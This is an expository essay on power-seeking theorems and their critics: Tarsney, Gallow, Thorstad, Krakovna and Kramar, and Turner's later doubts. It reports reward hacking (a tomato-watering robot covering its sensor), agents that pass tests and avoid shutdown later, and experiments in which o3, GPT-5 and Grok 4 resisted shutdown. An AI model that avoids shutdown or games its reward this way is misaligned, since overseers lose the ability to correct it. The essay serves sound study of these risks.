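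Tarsney suggests that an agent that survives can usually still bring about whatever its death would have, since it can do nothing and get much the same result. He concedes that this is an idealization and that most real choices rule out some options.

Ignorance also leaves many choices undecided. Suppose there are ten outcomes, and an agent can either remove one outcome and get each of the other nine with equal probability, or raise one outcome's probability to 1/4 and leave each of the others with probability 1/12. An agent that values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 should remove the bad one, for an expected utility of 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0 should raise the good one's probability, for an expected utility of 1/4 instead of 1/9.

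Tarsney's conditions allow an observer to be almost certain of facing one kind of agent, or almost certain of facing the other. So no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Preferring short programs doesn't settle which kind of agent to expect, because subtracting one kind of function from 1 gives the other kind and makes the program only a few bits longer.

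Tarsney thinks his results are more informative about agents that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, than about agents in a world with many competing powers. No expected utility maximizer can do better than absolute power, whatever it wants, and near-absolute power is almost as good. In a world with many competing powers, seeking power is risky and rules out options such as a quiet private life.

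The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has also studied what instrumental rationality favors when desires are selected at random. According to Tarsney, Gallow finds some convergent instrumental goals but doesn't count power among them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* describes one of his findings as a possible tendency to keep options open. Gallow argues that disempowering humans might not keep options open, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with. An agent can also want an option to remain open without wanting to make that as likely as possible.

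Gallow also objects that some definitions of power make it true by definition that power is useful. Tarsney accepts that his own proofs for the simplest definitions are elementary, but points out that they have consequences for behavior. If a position lets an agent shift probability in every direction, the agent will accept some risk of a bad outcome to reach that position, provided the risk is small enough.

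Ignorance therefore supports equal weights within each orbit. This also holds for ignorance of the state labels, because averaging the simplicity prior over all labelings makes it symmetric again. Using the prior on one particular machine requires knowing the encoding and having a reason to choose that machine. Tarsney does not argue that the goals of actual AI agents are anything like random.

### A designer's mistakes

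Turner suggested, when he presented his 2021 theorem on the simplicity prior, that one can often, but not always, think of a permutation as a way of misspecifying a reward. The orbit of a good reward function would then contain the mistakes its designer might make.

Many real mistakes in specifying a reward function aren't permutations of the intended one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* mentions an agent that was supposed to water tomatoes. Its reward depended on how few dry tomatoes were visible, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. With two tomatoes and one bucket, there are eight states. For each, the table lists the intended reward (the number of watered tomatoes) and the actual reward (the number that don't look dry).

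| | Neither watered | Only the first | Only the second | Both watered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended, bucket off | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Intended, bucket on | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Actual, bucket off | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Actual, bucket on | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The intended reward function assigns a reward of 2 to two states, while the actual one assigns it to five. Permuting rewards among states doesn't change how many states receive each value, so the actual function is not in the orbit of the intended one.

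Description length fits such mistakes better. Let $K(R' \mid R)$ be the length of the shortest program that computes the mistaken reward $R'$ given the intended reward $R$. Describing a wrong sensor or a reversed sign takes only a few bits, while describing a swap of two states with patternless labels takes about 60 bits. A programmer is also much more likely to make either of the first two mistakes than to swap two arbitrary states out of a million. So for rewards written as code, weights of $2^{-K(R' \mid R)}$ are a reasonable starting point.

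A simplicity weighting does not account for testing. If a sign error makes a robot switch itself off at once, the programmer will notice and correct it. An error that makes the robot behave well in tests and avoid shutdown later is more likely to go uncorrected. Testing therefore shifts weight toward rewards that keep the robot running, even if the original errors were evenly divided between those that favor shutdown and those that favor avoiding it.

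Using these weights also assumes that designers write goals as short programs. David Thorstad argues in the same paper that we can't take this for granted with advanced systems, because language models can interpret imperfect instructions. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up research, it refused on moral grounds. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an agent would do, but it illustrates why we may learn little about the goal a system acts on from the length of the literal instruction.

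### Agents that could easily have arisen

Thorstad has a more basic objection to arguing from permuted goals, which applies however those goals are weighted. An agent maximizes its own values, not rearrangements of them, so we can't directly infer what it will do from facts about the rearrangements.

His example uses an environment with eight states. From the start, an agent can shut down, enter a left room or enter a right room, and it can't leave a room once it has entered. Each room has an entrance and two inner states, and the agent can move back and forth between the inner states. It can also stay in any inner state except one on the left. The agent values shutdown at 3, each inner state on the left at 2, each inner state on the right at 1, and everything else at 0, so it shuts down. If we swap the 3 with one of the 1s, it enters the right room instead.

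Thorstad thinks the most natural reading is that the agent is lucky to favor shutdown, because slightly different training could easily have given it rearranged values. But the theorems don't model training, so they can't show which values could easily have arisen.

In the example, shutdown is strictly best under average reward in only 19 percent of the agent's orbit. But 21 of the 28 ways to swap two states leave the 3 in place, so the agent still shuts down after those swaps. If similar training produces values at most one swap away, most of the agents that could easily have arisen favor shutdown.

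The measure of nearness that the simplicity prior suggests, $K(R' \mid R)$, gives implausible results for learned values. It is small when two reward functions have closely related programs, so the negative of any reward function is only a few bits away from it. In this example, negation makes the right room best, so an agent that avoids shutdown counts as very near. The measure also puts Thorstad equally close to preferring robbing the old lady to helping her, and he denies being that close.

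Description length can also overstate how far apart two agents are. Suppose an agent's values depend on 1,000 weights, and a second training run changes each by a small random amount. Describing each change to three binary digits takes about 3,000 bits in total, so the two agents are extremely far apart in description length, although they may behave almost identically. Nearness in training depends on what the agents experience and how they learn from it, so description length alone doesn't answer Thorstad's objection.

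### Goals that training produces

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) adds training to the theory. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the model, an agent visits only some states during training. It learns a reward function that leads to optimal behavior in those states, and all reward functions that do so are equally likely.

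After training, the agent reaches a new state, where one action shuts it down and others lead to states it has never seen. At least one of these is recurrent, meaning some policy always returns to it. Suppose the agent has learned a reward function that makes shutdown optimal. Swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and the recurrent state gives another function that fits the training equally well. If the agent discounts future rewards only slightly, shutdown is not optimal under this new function. With many recurrent states, each reward function that favors shutdown has many such counterparts that don't, so the agent very probably avoids shutdown.

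Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these functions are equally likely. A person who has learned not to steal is more likely to walk away from an unguarded albino snake than to steal it, even if they have never seen one before. He argues that trained systems also learn features such as theft and apply them to new cases, though imperfectly.

Equal weights also have a technical problem, because infinitely many reward functions may fit. Thorstad suggests limiting and rounding the rewards to make the set finite. A simplicity weighting doesn't need this step, and it also favors rules that extend from old cases to new ones. For example, a rule against stealing snakes is shorter than the same rule with an exception for albino snakes.

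But the shortest rule that fits the training may not be the one the designers wanted. Suppose a robot learns to collect coins, and nobody asks it to shut down during training. Both "maximize coins" and "maximize coins, but shut down when asked" fit its experience. If the second rule takes 10 more bits, the first gets 1,024 times as much weight, and a robot that follows the first may resist shutdown to collect more coins. If training includes shutdown requests that the robot must obey, the shorter rule no longer fits. In this example, the robot's response to shutdown depends more on what the training includes than on how many states it leaves out. Thorstad agrees that agents should have ample experience with shutdown requests in training, but says that Krakovna and Kramar's theorem doesn't show that they lack this experience.

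### Simple functions and simple goals

Neural networks can favor simple functions without any explicit penalty on length, a tendency that researchers call simplicity bias. A single artificial neuron with two yes-or-no inputs already has it. The neuron adds a weight for each input that is 1, adds a further number called the bias, and outputs 1 if the total is positive. If all three numbers are independent standard normal draws, then

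- it ignores both inputs with probability 55 percent,
- it copies or inverts one input and ignores the other with probability 19 percent,
- it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1 with probability 1.5 percent.

There are 16 functions of two yes-or-no inputs, so if all were equally likely, the two that ignore both inputs would have a combined probability of 12.5 percent. Their combined probability is much higher for a random neuron because many different parameter settings produce them. A single random neuron can't show how strong this tendency is in a large trained network, whose parameters are not random draws.

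Even a strong tendency toward simplicity would apply to the agent's policy, the function from inputs to actions, rather than to its goal. An agent with a constant reward function is indifferent between all actions, while an agent with a constant policy always takes the same action, which could be pressing an off switch.

In the toy environment, favoring policies with short descriptions can give very different results from favoring reward functions with short descriptions. If shutdown has the label 733,412, its reward function has about 4 billionths of the total weight under the delta code. Suppose we instead weight policies, describing each with one bit for the first action and, if the robot goes to the hub, the delta code for the label of its chosen ending. The policy of shutting down then takes one bit, so it has about half the total weight, whatever its label and however many endings can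 be reached from the hub.

A goal can also be much simpler than any policy a network can use to achieve it. The rules of chess, including what counts as a win, fit on a few pages. A short program could play perfectly by searching every possible game, but no network could run that search. A network has to store a great deal of knowledge about positions instead, so most of the complexity of what it learns does not come from its goal.

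Some writers on AI risk weight plans by length. They argue that if a plan were picked at random from those that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, with shorter plans more likely, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. They take this to be a fact about the plans, not about an AI's psychology. Turner replied that the weighting is an assumption about how an AI chooses plans. For example, an agent that refuses to lie might accept a lower chance of success and keep looking for an honest plan.

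Experiments can test what trained systems do without assuming any prior. Thorstad discusses a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models math problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that explaining exactly how to comply eliminated shutdown avoidance in the three leading models it tested.

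Thorstad considers this limited evidence because no run involved serious harm, but it does show that an added instruction can change a system's behavior almost completely. A prior over fixed reward functions would have to include functions that depend on instructions, and the number of states the system can reach is little help in deciding how much weight to give those functions.

### Turner's later judgments

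Turner has come to doubt that the theorems are very relevant to trained AI systems. In a 2023 note on his earlier post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, he called the post "practically irrelevant to alignment", the same verdict he gave his work on feature-based rewards, because it gives a very unrealistic picture of what reward does in reinforcement learning. In 2024 he wrote in a note on the post with the simplicity theorem that he no longer endorsed it. He still considered its technical explanations correct but thought its speculation was wrong, including its remarks on how common deceptive AI systems would be.

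A separate note on the same post explains his view of reward. Treating a reward function as the specification of an agent's goal is a mistake, he writes, because in many cases a reward works more like a learning rate, the number that sets how far each experience changes the network. In one common training method, for example, each trial changes the network's parameters in proportion to

$$\text{learning rate} \times \text{reward},$$

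in the direction that makes the action just taken more likely. Doubling the reward on one trial has the same effect as doubling the learning rate for that trial. If the agent never tries an action, the reward for that action never enters the calculation, however high it is. Two reward functions that differ only on untried actions therefore produce the same network, even if they make opposite actions optimal.

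Turner also wrote that he was wrong to reject a critic's view that thinking about optimal policies is misguided. He still thinks the theorems reveal something interesting about utility functions that an agent represents internally. If so, a simplicity prior would have to weight those functions by how easily a network can represent and learn them, not by the length of the developers' reward program.
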